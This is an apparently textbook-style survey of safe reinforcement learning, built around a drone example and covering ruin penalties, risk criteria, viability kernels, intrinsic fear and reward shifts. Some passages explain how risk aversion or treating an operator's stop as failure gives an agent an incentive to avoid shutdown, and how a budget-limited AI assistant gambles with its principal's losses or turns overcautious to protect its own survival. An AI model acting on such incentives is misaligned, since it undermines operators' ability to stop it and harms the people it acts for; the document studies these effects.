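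Worst-case optimisation ranks policies by the lowest return each could produce, whatever its probability. For A that is −1,000, so the agent picks B. When every policy could end in ruin, the worst case may not distinguish between them, as Geibel and Wysotzki found on their grid. Worst-case optimisation can even favour the more dangerous policy. If the high path carried a one-in-a-million risk of a crash, the worst outcome on either path would be a crash after one step. By then the drone would have earned 3 on the low path and 1 on the high path, so it would choose the low path.

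A milder version, the robust Markov decision process, still averages over random outcomes but assumes the worst about probabilities the designer doesn't know exactly. If the crash risk on the low path could be anywhere from 0.5% to 3% per step, the drone plans for 3%. At that risk, the low path is worth about 76, so the drone flies high.

The table compares the criteria on the original choice. The last column keeps A's two returns fixed and varies its probability of ruin.

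| Criterion | Score of A | Choice | Highest ruin probability at which the agent would take A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 89 | A | 1.8% |
| Ruin cap of 2% | 89, within the cap | A | 1.8% |
| Ruin cap of 0.5%, no randomising | over the cap | B | 0.5% |
| CVaR at 5% | −120 | B | 0.09% |
| Exponential utility, β = 0.0001 | 88 | A | 1.7% |
| Exponential utility, β = 0.01 | −540 | B | 0.0004% |
| Worst case | −1,000 | B | 0 |
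| Lexicographic rule | 1% ruin, then 89 | B | 0 |

The criteria also differ in how they treat an ending that isn't a failure. Suppose a policy returns 100, except that in 1% of runs an operator shuts the agent down before it earns anything. An agent that maximises the mean would give up at most 1 unit of return to remove that possibility. An agent that maximises CVaR at the 5% level would give up as much as 20, and one that optimises for the worst case as much as 100. None of these agents has a shutdown penalty. Under a ruin cap or a lexicographic rule, shutdown counts against a policy only through the lost reward, unless the designer lists it as an error state. Risk aversion over returns can thus give an agent a stronger incentive to avoid shutdown, although some researchers hope to use risk aversion to keep powerful agents cooperative.

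### What a single reward function cannot express

A designer could try to get the same effect as any of these criteria by changing the reward function and maximising expected return as usual. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies when this is possible with a Markov reward, which can't depend on earlier events. The paper requires the reward's expected return to rank all policies in the same order as the criterion.

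Where a criterion combines several objectives, they proved that a single reward can reproduce it only if the criterion amounts to a fixed weighted sum of those objectives. Constraints and lexicographic rules don't, except in degenerate cases such as a cap that every policy meets. The agent that tosses a coin between A and B illustrates the problem. Suppose it follows A with probability w, and the designer adds an extra penalty C for ruin. Its expected return is

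80 + w(9 − 0.01C).

The best w is 1 if C is below 900 and 0 if C is above 900. At exactly 900, every w scores 80. The 0.5% cap makes w = 0.5 the single best choice, which no penalty can do. A large enough penalty may still be an adequate substitute for the cap when the designer only needs the agent to choose the safe policy.

Exponential utility fails for a different reason. Skalse and Abate proved that, when the discount factor γ is at least 0.5, two reward functions can rank all conceivable runs in the same order only if one return is a rescaled and shifted copy of the other. Taking the exponential or logarithm of a return does more than rescale and shift it, so no other reward function can have the result as its return.

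A similar obstacle applies to CVaR, though their theorems don't cover it by name. With a Markov reward, there is always an optimal policy that ignores the past, but the best CVaR policy generally depends on how much reward the agent has already collected. *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for an agent that minimises the probability of its return falling below a threshold. If the threshold is 80, an agent that has earned 75 needs only a small, safe gain, while one that has earned 10 may need to gamble.

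These results concern the ranking of all policies. Any single deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal under some Markov reward. Skalse and Abate care about the full ranking because training on a complex task rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly.

Designers can overcome part of the limit by including the running total of reward in the state. To maximise CVaR for a given y, they can then give the agent zero reward until the run ends, and then −max(y − total, 0). The agent has to learn from a single reward per run, and that reward is negative whenever the run ends with the total below y, even if an operator stopped it.

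## How large must a ruin penalty be before the best policy is safe?

The drone's best policy switches from the low path to the high path when C exceeds about 102. Each step on the low path earns 2 points more than a step on the high path, but it also carries a 1% chance of a crash. A crash costs the drone C plus the 100 points it could still have earned by flying high. Since the loss comes one step later, γ = 0.99 applies to it, and the low path stops being worthwhile when

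0.99 × 0.01 × (100 + C) > 2,

which gives C > 102. Beyond that point the size of the penalty makes no difference. The drone never takes the risk and never pays, so its value stays at 100 whether C is 103 or a million.

A crash therefore has to reduce the agent's total reward by about 202 points, and 100 of those come from lost future reward. If the designer added 1 point per step to both paths, the high path would be worth 200 and C would only need to be just over 2. If the designer subtracted 1 point per step instead, the high path would be worth nothing and C would have to exceed 202.

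The penalty must be larger when crashes are rarer. The threshold is about 1,920 when the crash risk on the low path is 0.1% per step, and about 20,100 when it is 0.01%.

The same reasoning applies to any two policies. The safer one scores higher when

C > (expected return it gives up) / (probability of ruin it removes),

with both quantities discounted and the return measured before any penalty. By flying high the drone gives up 50.8 points of return and removes a discounted ruin probability of 0.497, and the ratio is again 102. For the safest policy to be the best one overall, C must exceed this ratio for every riskier policy. A penalty can look enormous beside the reward for a single step and still be too small, because the accident is so rare.

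In a deterministic environment, the ruin penalty limits how long a detour the agent will take to avoid ruin. Leahy, Mann and Serlin (2023), in *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, set the penalty for entering a bad region at a multiple of the penalty for an ordinary step. With a multiple of 50, the agent will accept a detour of up to 50 steps to stay out. They apply the multiple again for each worse kind of behaviour, so if the step penalty is 0.1, the larger penalties are 5, 250 and 12,500.

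Standard test tasks often use much smaller penalties. *SafeExplorer* (2026) lists the reward on the step that ends an episode in three simulated robot tasks. It is −1 for a running cheetah and 0 for the four-legged Go1. The Ant robot still receives its usual alive bonus of 1, minus small penalties for effort and contact, so falling hurts its total reward mainly through the loss of later bonuses.

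### When failure can be avoided for certain

Massiani and colleagues asked when a penalty produces exactly the same behaviour as a ban on failure. Their failure set contains the states the designer wants the agent never to enter. The viability kernel is the set of states from which the agent can still avoid failure for ever, so Thomas and colleagues' irrecoverable states lie outside it.

The theorem assumes that the agent's actions have deterministic effects and that an agent outside the kernel always fails within some fixed number of steps, T. Under these assumptions, there is a finite threshold, C\*. If the penalty exceeds it, every optimal policy stays inside the kernel and earns as much as any policy that never fails. This is because raising the penalty can make the value of every state outside the kernel arbitrarily low, but doesn't reduce the value of a policy that never incurs it.

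For an agent that acts in discrete steps, the theorem gives

C\* = [ r_out × (1 − γ^(T+1)) / (1 − γ) + (r_leave − r_stay) / γ − V_min ] / γ^T.

Here r_out is the highest reward per step outside the kernel. Multiplying it by the fraction beside it gives the discounted sum of T + 1 such rewards, which is the most a doomed agent could collect before it fails. The next term is the difference between r_leave, the highest reward for a step that doesn't lead into the kernel, and r_stay, the lowest reward for a step that does. It is divided by γ because the agent takes this step before the others. V_min is the value of the worst state inside the kernel under the best safe policy, so it is the least the agent could expect if it stayed safe. Dividing by γ^T at the end corrects for delay, since a penalty T steps away counts for only γ^T of its size.

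Because the formula uses the highest and lowest values anywhere in the environment, it gives a penalty that is certainly large enough, though a smaller one may also work. Designers seldom know the kernel or V_min, so they can rarely calculate C\* for a real system. The formula is more useful for identifying what raises the threshold.

### Failures that come long after the mistake

Dividing by γ^T can affect the required penalty more than anything else does. Suppose the drone can enter a canyon where it earns 3 per step. The canyon is too narrow to turn round in and ends in a rock wall up to 20 steps from the entrance. Outside the canyon, the drone can always earn 1 per step safely.

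| Discount factor γ | 1/γ²⁰ | Sufficient penalty C\* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.2 | none needed |
| 0.9 | 8.2 | 156 |
| 0.5 | 1.05 million | 8.4 million |

At γ = 0.99 the formula gives a negative number, because the safe reward the drone would lose is already worth more than anything it could collect in the canyon. At γ = 0.5 the wall is discounted so heavily that only a penalty in the millions would keep the drone out.

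A designer who can recognise a doomed state early can use a much smaller penalty. If entering the canyon itself counts as the failure, T is zero and a penalty of 5 is enough even at γ = 0.5. Massiani and colleagues likewise conclude that when one unviable state leads to another, the designer should penalise the earlier one.

Raising the discount factor doesn't always lower the penalty needed, as their example of a robot on a shelf shows. The robot loses 1 point per unit of time until it reaches the far end of the shelf, which takes 5 units from the ledge. If it drives off the ledge, it gains 1 point per unit of time while it falls, and it hits the floor after 1 unit. Time is continuous here, so a time constant τ replaces γ, and a smaller τ means a more short-sighted robot. Their formula, which is exact for this case, gives a threshold of about 59 at τ = 0.2, 4.4 at τ = 1 and 5.4 at τ = 10.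 A more far-sighted robot gives more weight to the penalty for hitting the floor, but also to the points it loses while crossing the shelf.

They also computed thresholds for a simplified satellite that fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range, with γ = 0.6. When the only reward was 1 point for being at the target orbit, any penalty above zero made the best policy safe. Designers usually want rewards that give the agent more guidance, to make the task easier to learn, but two such schemes raised the threshold to about a hundred times the size of the rewards. One gave the satellite points for being near the target height at any speed, even when it was moving too fast to avoid failure, and its threshold was 111. The other subtracted points for high speed and thruster use, which made some safe states score worse than states where failure was unavoidable, and its threshold was 136.

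### Choosing a penalty from rewards and values

The bound that Thomas and colleagues derived needs less information. The designer has to know the highest and lowest reward per step, and the number of steps H within which an irrecoverable state must lead to a violation. Their agent pays C on every step after the violation, and the condition is

C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max.

In the canyon, with γ = 0.9 and H = 20, this comes to about 13.5 per step, or a single penalty of about 135. This differs from 156 mostly because the two papers count the steps before failure slightly differently.

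The paper builds the bound into an algorithm called Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization, which learns a model of how the robot moves and uses it to simulate short sequences of actions. During training, the algorithm recalculates C from the highest and lowest rewards seen so far. With the paper's settings, γ = 0.99 and H = 10, the required penalty is modest. If rewards ranged from 0 to 1, it would be about 0.11 per step, equivalent to a single penalty of about 11.

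They tested the algorithm on four simulated robots: a hopper, a cheetah, an ant and a humanoid. An episode ended when the robot committed a violation, which meant falling or, for the cheetah, touching its head to the ground. Compared with four safe-learning methods that don't learn a model, the algorithm earned similar or higher returns with a fraction of the violations during training. Some of that advantage could come from the learned model, which lets the agent foresee a fall before it has experienced many. But the same algorithm with C set to zero had more violations, so the penalty contributed too. Larger values of C set by hand reduced violations further but made the return grow more slowly.

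The proof for an imperfect model has the agent assume the worst outcome its model allows. The experiments used an average instead, because assuming the worst seemed to make the agent too timid to explore. The guarantee therefore doesn't strictly cover the experiments.

Random outcomes make it harder to derive a sufficient penalty. In an appendix, Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension in which a safe action has less than a probability p of ever leading to a violation, and an unsafe one has at least a probability q of doing so within H steps. The required penalty has qγ^H − p in its denominator, so the derivation works only if qγ^H is larger than p. But they also note that q can't be larger than p, so this condition can't be met, whatever the penalty. This follows from the ratio at the start of this section. If one action is just below the permitted risk and another is just above it, choosing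 the safer one removes almost no risk, so the penalty needed to justify even a small sacrifice of reward has no upper limit. The extension would need a clear gap between the risks of safe and unsafe actions.

*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2024) instead defines the Minmax penalty as the smallest penalty on unsafe endings that makes the optimal policy as safe as possible, whatever the task rewards are. A policy is as safe as possible when it has the lowest achievable probability of an unsafe ending, which needn't be zero. The paper bounds the penalty using the environment's diameter and controllability.

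The ratio again shows why two such properties are enough. Suppose every run ends within D steps and each reward lies between r_min ≤ 0 and r_max ≥ 0. Two policies can then differ in total reward by at most D(r_max − r_min). If the safest policy's probability of ruin is at least k lower than that of any riskier policy, a penalty above D(r_max − r_min)/k is sufficient. With runs of 100 steps, rewards from −1 to 1 and k = 0.1, any penalty above 2,000 is sufficient.

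A penalty that must work for every possible task is usually larger than any one task needs. Nangue Tasse and colleagues also proved that estimating the Minmax penalty accurately is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in general. In practice, they estimate a suitable penalty from the values the agent has learned. In a grid world with lava, an agent trained this way took a short or a long safe route to its goal depending on how unreliable its movements were. In Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks with hazards, it learned safer policies than the methods they compared it with. They point out that constrained methods usually run with a generous cost limit, such as 25, and generally fail to minimise unsafe endings when the limit is zero.

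*An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) presents the newest version of the method, which is even simpler. The agent sets the penalty to the difference between the highest and lowest state values it has estimated. This was effective in their experiments on simulated control tasks with many dimensions. It would probably also work for the drone. The low path is worth 151 before any penalty, so if the lowest estimate is 0, the penalty is 151, which is above the threshold of 102. If the crash risk were 0.1% per step, the same rule would give a penalty of about 273, far below the 1,920 required. The rule measures how much reward is at stake, but the threshold also depends on how rare the accident is. The penalty could grow if the drone also visited states where a crash was already unavoidable, since their low values would widen the difference.

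*Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) makes a similar comparison for agents that learn only from recorded data. Its method lowers the estimated value of unsafe actions, and of actions the data don't cover, until it falls below the value of safe actions.

### Agents that act partly at random

Many current algorithms reward the agent for keeping its options open. Soft actor-critic, the basis of Thomas and colleagues' algorithm, adds a bonus for entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads probability over the available actions. A number called the temperature sets the size of the bonus.

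With such a bonus, no finite penalty makes the policy completely safe, because the optimal policy gives every action a probability above zero. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Viability of Future Actions* when they extended the threshold theorem. An action's probability shrinks exponentially as its value falls. With two actions and a temperature of 1, an unsafe action worth 10 points less than the safe one has a probability of about 1 in 22,000. At a temperature of 10, its probability is 27%.

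A large enough penalty can still make every unsafe action as unlikely as the designer wants. Above a finite threshold, the policy's most likely action in each viable state is also safe, so a designer can train with the bonus and then deploy an agent that always takes its most likely action. But the penalty must rise with the temperature, because a high enough temperature overcomes any fixed penalty.

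The entropy bonus also has an advantage, because fewer actions are safe near a cliff edge and an agent that values having many options therefore keeps its distance. The 2025 experimenters trained a simulated pendulum to lean towards an angle of 40°, which its motor was too weak to hold, with a penalty of 90 for tipping past 90°. Agents trained at higher temperatures stayed closer to upright and, when they took their most likely actions, withstood stronger random disturbances. A hopping robot with a penalty of 500 for unhealthy postures also became more robust at higher temperatures, but in some cases it learned to stand still and collect its reward for staying healthy.

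### Why a penalty can't hold risk at a permitted level

Everything so far concerns making ruin as unlikely as possible, but designers often want to allow a small risk instead. No penalty could reproduce the 0.5% cap in the choice between policies A and B, and Massiani and colleagues give a two-state example of the same problem. In one state, the agent can either stay put safely for no reward or take an action that earns a reward of 1 and leads to failure. The discount factor is 0.1 and the permitted discounted risk is 0.01.

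If the agent takes the risky action with probability θ, the paper puts both its expected return and its discounted risk at 0.1θ. The best policy within the limit is therefore θ = 0.1. With a penalty C in place of the limit, the score is

0.1θ × (1 − 0.1C).

The agent's best policy is to always take the risky action if C is below 10, and never to take it if C is above 10. At exactly 10 every θ scores zero, so a policy that fails every time scores as well as the one the designer wanted. The critical penalty doesn't depend on how much risk the designer allowed, and would also be 10 if the permitted risk were 0.001 or 0.05.

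Likewise, no penalty would make the drone take exactly the ten low steps that a 10% lifetime cap allows. At the drone's threshold penalty of about 102, taking ten low steps scores the same as taking ten thousand.

This is compatible with strong duality, the standard result that some penalty matches any such limit, because strong duality guarantees only that at least one optimal policy of the penalised problem also solves the constrained one. An algorithm that finds the right penalty may still return an optimal policy that doesn't. Massiani and colleagues note that algorithms that adjust the penalty during training typically rely on the assumption that the policy they find respects the limit.

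A limit of zero avoids the problem because it restricts individual actions. The designer could delete every action that takes the agent out of the viability kernel and let the agent maximise reward with the rest. At least one optimal policy is then deterministic, and a large penalty has the same effect as deleting the actions.

### What the guarantee assumes

The theorem is useful only if a risk-free policy exists and is worth having. Suppose the high path carried a one-in-a-million chance of a crash per step, and the drone could also stay on the ground and earn nothing. A penalty between about 102 and 1.01 million makes it fly high. Above that, the best policy is never to take off. If staying on the ground weren't an option, no penalty would make the drone completely safe. Massiani and colleagues expect their result to extend to unpredictable disturbances when the agent can withstand all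 of them. When it can't, they recommend a limit on risk and expect penalties to harm performance.

*The Weakest Link* (2026) trains a language model to reason while keeping a measure of cost below a limit at every point in its answer. As the penalty grows without bound, the optimal policy almost surely stays within the limit, provided that some policy has a finite value. If no policy can meet the limit, every policy's value falls to minus infinity and the penalty no longer distinguishes between them. To avoid this, the paper sets the limit using correct answers from a model trained by imitation, which guarantees that at least some answers can meet it.

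The designer also has to label failure correctly. If the code counts only collisions with the ground, a drone that clips a power line receives no penalty. But if the code counts an operator's stop as a failure, the theorem applies to the stop too, and above the threshold the optimal policy gives up any amount of task reward to avoid being stopped.

Finally, the guarantee applies to optimal policies, and training may not find one. In the proof, lowering the value of a doomed state leaves the values of safe states unchanged. But a neural network uses the same parameters to estimate both, so a huge penalty on one state can distort its estimates for others nearby. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether any finite penalty guarantees safety in that case, and suggest using the smallest penalty that is large enough.

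## When does a heavier penalty fail to make an agent more careful?

Suppose the drone no longer has a safe path. Every flight earns 1 per step with a 1% chance of a crash per step, and the only alternative is to stay parked and earn nothing. By the formula for V, flying is worth

(1 − 0.0099C) / 0.0199.

This value is about 50 with no penalty and reaches zero when C is about 101. Raising C from 0 to 100 does not change how the drone behaves, because it cannot fly any more carefully. Above about 101, it does best to stay parked forever.

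If the drone can't park, a heavy penalty can make it give up a lot of reward for very little safety. Suppose one path earns 3 per step with a 1% crash risk and another earns 1 with a 0.9% risk. Once C exceeds about 3,700, the drone gives up two-thirds of its reward per step to lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points. As C grows, the drone accepts the same loss for ever smaller reductions in risk, until it in effect follows the lexicographic rule and compares probabilities of ruin first.

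A drone that is still learning can end up staying parked at a much lower penalty. Suppose a skilled drone flies the original high path without risk, but a novice crashes on 10% of its steps there. For the novice, parking is better than flying once C exceeds about 10. The designer needs a C above 102 to keep the skilled drone off the low path, and at that setting the novice stays parked and never gets the practice it needs.

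Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, discuss a possible argument for lenient collision penalties, which is that a heavy penalty could lead an algorithm to learn, correctly, that it doesn't yet drive well enough to drive at all. They would keep the full penalty in the definition of the task, but start training with a small weight on collisions and raise it as the driving improves. Another option is to start from a policy that already drives fairly well.

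### Penalties that are smaller than they look

Leniency has its own cost, and Knox and colleagues devised a test to measure it. They compare three trips. In one the car stays parked, in another it reaches its destination, and in the third it drives well until it crashes halfway. They then find the probability of success, p, at which setting out scores the same as staying parked:

G(parked) = p × G(arrival) + (1 − p) × G(crash).

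In the paper's worked example, parking scores −5, arriving 10 and crashing −10, so setting out scores better than parking on average whenever more than one trip in four succeeds. If each trip is 1 km long, a car at that threshold completes an average of a third of a trip per crash and drives another half a kilometre on the trip that ends in the crash. That is 0.83 km per collision, which a designer can compare with the record of human drivers.

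Knox and colleagues applied the test to nine published reward functions, one of them for a racing game. Seven failed before any calculation because they scored crashing above staying parked. One of the seven subtracts 10 points for a collision but gives up to 5 points for speed every tenth of a second, so about a fifth of a second of good driving makes up for a collision. On a 125-metre route, a car that crashes halfway scores 601.5, while one that stays parked until time runs out scores −50.

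The stricter of the other two subtracts at least 500 points for a collision, and more at higher speeds. It still favours driving even if the car crashes once per kilometre. The same paper roughly estimates that a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 crashes about once every 2,000 km.

The collision penalty would have to be about 20 million instead of 10 for the 125-metre route to meet even that standard. The standard requires some 16,000 completed trips for every crash, and each completed trip scores 1,275 points more than staying parked. The rarity of crashes raises the required penalty here, just as rarity raised the drone's threshold from 102 to 20,100.

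These reward functions don't favour crashing over arriving. On the 125-metre route, arriving scores 1,225, about twice as much as crashing, so an agent that can drive safely has good reason to do so. The test concerns an agent that can't drive safely, and under most of these functions it would still set out.

The penalties probably ended up so low because of how researchers chose them. Knox and colleagues learned how eight reward functions were designed, and in every case the designers had adjusted the weights by trial and error until the algorithm learned to drive acceptably. A weight chosen this way suits the skill of the agent in training, not the harm a crash would do. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every term in money instead. The US Department of Transportation, for example, put the value of a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020.

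*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still describes the basic collision penalty as a negative number that the designer sets by hand. Some designers scale it by the speed of impact or the damage. But if only collisions are penalized, a near miss gets the same score as a safe drive, so others add a penalty that grows as the estimated time to a collision shrinks.

### Forgetting the catastrophe

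A penalty of the right size can still lose its effect during training. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) studied this in deep Q-networks, which use a neural network to estimate the value of each action. The network usually trains on a replay buffer, a store of the agent's recent experiences. Once the agent has learned to avoid a catastrophe, new experiences gradually push the old failures out of the buffer. Without those failures to train on, the network's estimates for the dangerous states can drift upwards until the agent fails again.

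A larger penalty doesn't help when the network rarely trains on failures, because the penalty affects the network only through experiences in which the agent received it. Keeping every experience doesn't solve this either. If 100 of 10 million stored steps are failures, an average of one in every 100,000 training samples is a failure, and that share keeps falling as long as the agent avoids failing again.

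The paper demonstrates the problem in a toy environment called Adventure Seeker. A player on a hillside can move left or right and earns more reward higher up, but falls off if it goes too far. The game is simple enough to solve exactly, yet the standard network kept returning to the edge for as long as it kept learning. Lipton and colleagues also tried replaying failures more often than other experiences, but this didn't help.

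Their remedy, intrinsic fear, trains a second network to predict the probability that a state will lead to catastrophe within a set number of steps, which they call the fear radius. After each catastrophe, the algorithm stores the states just before it in a separate danger buffer. It never discards them, which is practical because catastrophes are rare. Half of the second network's training examples come from this buffer and half from a buffer of safe states, however rare failures have become. The first network then learns from a reduced target:

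new target = usual target − λ × predicted probability of catastrophe.

In Adventure Seeker, with a fear factor λ of 40 and a radius of 5 steps, the agent did not fall after the first 14 episodes in any of the five runs. On the cart-and-pole task, a standard network typically failed 4,000 to 5,000 times, while the more successful agents with intrinsic fear failed a few hundred times over millions of steps.

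When the radius was too short, the second network classified states as dangerous only once the pole was certain to fall. But early in training the pole fell within 20 steps, so a radius of 20 labelled every state dangerous. Lipton and colleagues therefore increased λ gradually over the first million steps, much as Knox and colleagues recommend for collision penalties.

The results were less clear on Seaquest, an Atari game in which each lost life counted as a catastrophe. The agent with intrinsic fear earned more reward but lost lives at a similar rate. It seemed to lose fewer lives at first and later to accept more losses in return for a higher score.

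Lipton and colleagues also proved a limit on how much the method can lower reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the original best policy spends at most a fraction ε of its time in danger states, then training with a perfectly accurate fear network lowers the best policy's average reward by at most λε. With λ = 40 and ε = 0.001, that is 0.04 per step. With ε = 0.025, the bound is 1, the whole range of the reward, so it guarantees nothing. The method therefore best suits tasks where good policies rarely enter danger states. Lipton and colleagues also doubt that it would work where a single action could cause a catastrophe from any state. Later work includes *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025), which draws on research into how people acquire and lose fears.

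### Gambling to survive

Sometimes the policy with the lowest probability of ruin is a large gamble. Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage worked out the classic case in a 1965 book on gambling, and Siegrist explains it step by step in *How to Gamble If You Must*. A gambler with $10 needs $20 and plays until she reaches it or has nothing left. She bets on red at an American roulette wheel, where she wins with probability p = 18/38 and loses with probability q = 20/38.

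If she bets everything at once, she succeeds 47% of the time. If she bets $1 at a time, her chance of turning x dollars into a dollars is

((q/p)ˣ − 1) / ((q/p)ᵃ − 1),

which for x = 10 and a = 20 is only 26%.

Small bets do worse because the casino keeps, on average, about 5% of everything she stakes. With the single large bet, she stakes $10 and loses 53 cents on average. With $1 bets, she plays about 92 rounds, so she stakes about $92 in total and loses $4.83 on average. The best way to reach a target in an unfair game is to stake as little money in total as possible.

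Dubins and Savage proved that no strategy does better than bold play, in which the gambler always stakes all her money, or only the amount she still needs if that is less. Infinitely many other strategies do equally well. If she starts with $10 and her target is $80 instead of $20, bold play succeeds 10.6% of the time and bets of $1 succeed 0.04% of the time. Random's *Optimal Strategies*, a chapter of an online probability text, proves that no strategy could exceed 12.5%, the starting sum divided by the target. Chen, in *On optimality of bold play for primitive casinos*, reports that bold play remains optimal for even-money bets when inflation keeps raising the target. If the odds favour the gambler and $1 is the smallest bet, she should bet $1 at a time.

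A ruin penalty has no effect on this gambler. Let reaching the target be worth B, let ruin cost C, and let P be her probability of reaching the target. Ignoring discounting, her expected score is

PB − (1 − P)C = P(B + C) − C.

Whatever C is, she maximises this by maximising P, which means playing boldly. If she were free to walk away with her $10, a large enough C would stop her from playing. But an agent that must pass some threshold to survive can't walk away. If the drone's battery is too low for the safe route home, a risky shortcut is its most careful option, and a heavier penalty for crashing won't change that.

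### Whose ruin the penalty counts

An agent may also gamble because someone else will bear part of the loss. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) models an agent with a budget that rises and falls with its rewards. The run ends when the budget reaches zero. The model builds on the survival bandit, a problem in which a player repeatedly chooses among uncertain payoffs and must avoid going broke.

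An agent with budget b can't lose more than b, so a reward of R changes its total by max(−b, R). Economists call this limited liability. The person or firm the agent acts for, its principal, may have to pay whatever the budget doesn't cover.

The main example is an AI assistant whose budget is the user's satisfaction. The user leaves when it runs out. A moderate answer earns 10 with probability 90% and loses 20 otherwise, for an average of 7. A very detailed answer earns 10 with probability 95% and loses 100 otherwise, for an average of 4.5. With a budget of 10 and one answer left to give, the assistant can lose only 10 either way. Its own average is then 8 for the moderate answer and 9 for the detailed one, so it gives the detailed one.

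Raising the penalty for the bad outcome from 100 to a million would change nothing, because the assistant's loss would still be capped at 10. Jarne Ornia and colleagues conclude that penalising bad outcomes isn't effective for such an agent. They propose raising the rewards for actions that can't lead to those outcomes, though in some problems no such action exists.

Another of their examples is a three-round game that starts with $1. In each round the agent can take $1 for certain or toss a coin to win or lose $10. The average gain from a toss is zero, but an agent that goes broke owes nothing. If the agent tosses the coin first and then plays optimally, it expects to finish with $6.88, compared with $6.50 if it takes the dollar first. When allowed to reason at length, three language models from 2025 also chose the coin, though the trial was informal.

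The agent's best plan is bad for a principal who must cover the debts. Under that plan, the agent goes broke in 62.5% of games and the principal ends up with $1.25 on average, compared with $4 if the agent takes the dollar every time.

With a small budget and many rounds to come, the agent can instead be more cautious than the principal would want. The assistant has a lot of future reward to protect, so it asks the user for more detail, which earns only 1 but never risks ending the conversation. With a large enough budget, it gives the moderate answer that the principal would want. Both departures from the principal's interest come from the agent's interest in its own survival, and neither requires an explicit ruin penalty.

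The conclusion about penalties depends on the cap. The drone's C isn't limited by any budget, so it counts in full. If a designer likewise scored the assistant on all the principal's losses, including those that exceed the budget, the detailed answer would again be worth 4.5.

But the drone's penalty applies to its own crash, which may not be the harm that matters most. Suppose the drone is losing height over a street. It can ditch in a river, which destroys it and hurts nobody, or try to recover, which leaves it flying but has a 10% chance of hitting a pedestrian. Ditching incurs the penalty C and loses about 100 points of future reward. If the objective doesn't count injuries to other people, trying to recover loses nothing, so the drone will try to recover however large C is.

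If the designer adds a separate penalty H for hitting someone, the drone ditches only when

0.1 × H > C + 100.

With C at 103, H has to exceed 2,030 to keep the drone from endangering the pedestrian to save itself. If the designer raises C to 1,000 to make the drone more careful, H has to exceed 11,000. For any H between those two thresholds, the heavier ruin penalty makes the drone endanger the pedestrian.

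## Why do some agents prolong an episode and others rush to end it?

On the high path, the drone earns a point for every step, so any ending makes it lose future points, even without a penalty. Many designers instead subtract a little at each step to make the agent hurry. Ending the episode then lets the agent avoid future deductions, so a ruin penalty deters it only if the penalty is larger than the deductions avoided.

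Suppose an agent can end its run now for a terminal reward K, which is negative if the ending carries a penalty. It can also take one more step, earn r, and end the run after that, which is worth r + γK. Waiting is better if

r > (1 − γ)K.

In general, an agent delays the end of an episode when continuing is worth more than the terminal reward, and hastens it when continuing is worth less. If the agent faces the same choice at every step, it keeps waiting for as long as continuing is worth more.

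With a penalty of 50 and γ = 0.99, the threshold is −0.5 per step. An agent that loses 0.3 per step would lose a discounted total of 30 by waiting forever, so it prolongs the episode, while one that loses 1 per step would lose 100, so it takes the penalty at once. Without discounting, the threshold is zero for any penalty, so only the sign of r matters.

A reward for staying alive can also make an agent prolong the episode without doing its task. When Pardo and colleagues trained their one-legged robot without discounting and without letting it observe the time, it learned to stand still and collect the bonus for staying alive.

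### Adding a constant to every reward

Suppose a designer adds a constant k to the reward at every step. In a task that never ends, this changes the return of every policy by the same amount, k/(1 − γ), so the best policy stays the best. If the run ends after T steps, the return changes by

k(1 + γ + … + γᵀ⁻¹) = k(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ),

or simply kT without discounting. This amount depends on T, and T depends on the policy. A positive k favours policies that make the run last, and a negative k favours policies that end it early.

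The shift can reverse the drone's behaviour. With a ruin penalty of 103, the high path is worth 100, the low path about 99.5, and diving into the ground about −101. If the designer then subtracts 5 from the reward for every step of flight, the high path is worth −400, the low path about −152, and diving about −106. The drone's best policy is now to crash on purpose, although the designer hasn't changed the ruin penalty or the difference in reward between the two paths.

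The reversal happens because the designer lowered the reward for flying but left the reward in the absorbing state at zero. If the designer subtracted 5 there too, a crashed drone would lose 5 points per step forever. Every policy's value would then fall by exactly 500, so the drone would fly high again.

### One penalty, five policies

*Making Complex Decisions*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, uses a grid of four columns and three rows to show how much the reward per step matters. The square in the second column of the middle row is blocked. The top right corner is an exit worth +1, and the square just below it is an exit worth −1. The agent starts in the bottom left corner. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. An agent that hits a wall stays where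 it is. There is no discounting, and every square except the exits gives the same reward per step.

| Reward per step | What the best policy does |
|---|---|
| Below −1.63 | Heads for the nearest exit, even if it is the −1 exit |
| −0.43 to −0.085 | Takes the shortest route to the +1 exit and risks slipping into the −1 exit |
| −0.04 | Takes the long way round instead of the shortcut past the −1 exit |
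| −0.022 to 0 | Never makes a move that could slip into the −1 exit |
| Above 0 | Stays out of both exits forever |

Other policies are best in the gaps between these ranges. The penalty at the bad exit is 1 throughout, and only the reward per step changes.

From the square beside the −1 exit, that exit is one move away and the +1 exit is two. The +1 exit is worth 2 more, so an agent whose moves never slipped would choose the −1 exit only if the penalty per step were more than 2. Slips make the longer route less attractive, so in the textbook's calculation the agent switches to the −1 exit once the penalty per step reaches about 1.63.

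When the penalty per step is very small, the best policy in the same square is to push away from the bad exit, into the blocked square. Four times out of five the agent stays where it is, and otherwise it slips safely up or down. Getting away takes five tries on average, but at 0.02 per step the total penalty is only 0.1. Moving up would be quicker, but the agent would have a 10% chance of slipping into the bad exit.

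If the agent receives a positive reward for each step, it avoids the good exit as carefully as the bad one. It can collect unlimited reward by staying on the grid, and it would give that up by leaving through either exit.

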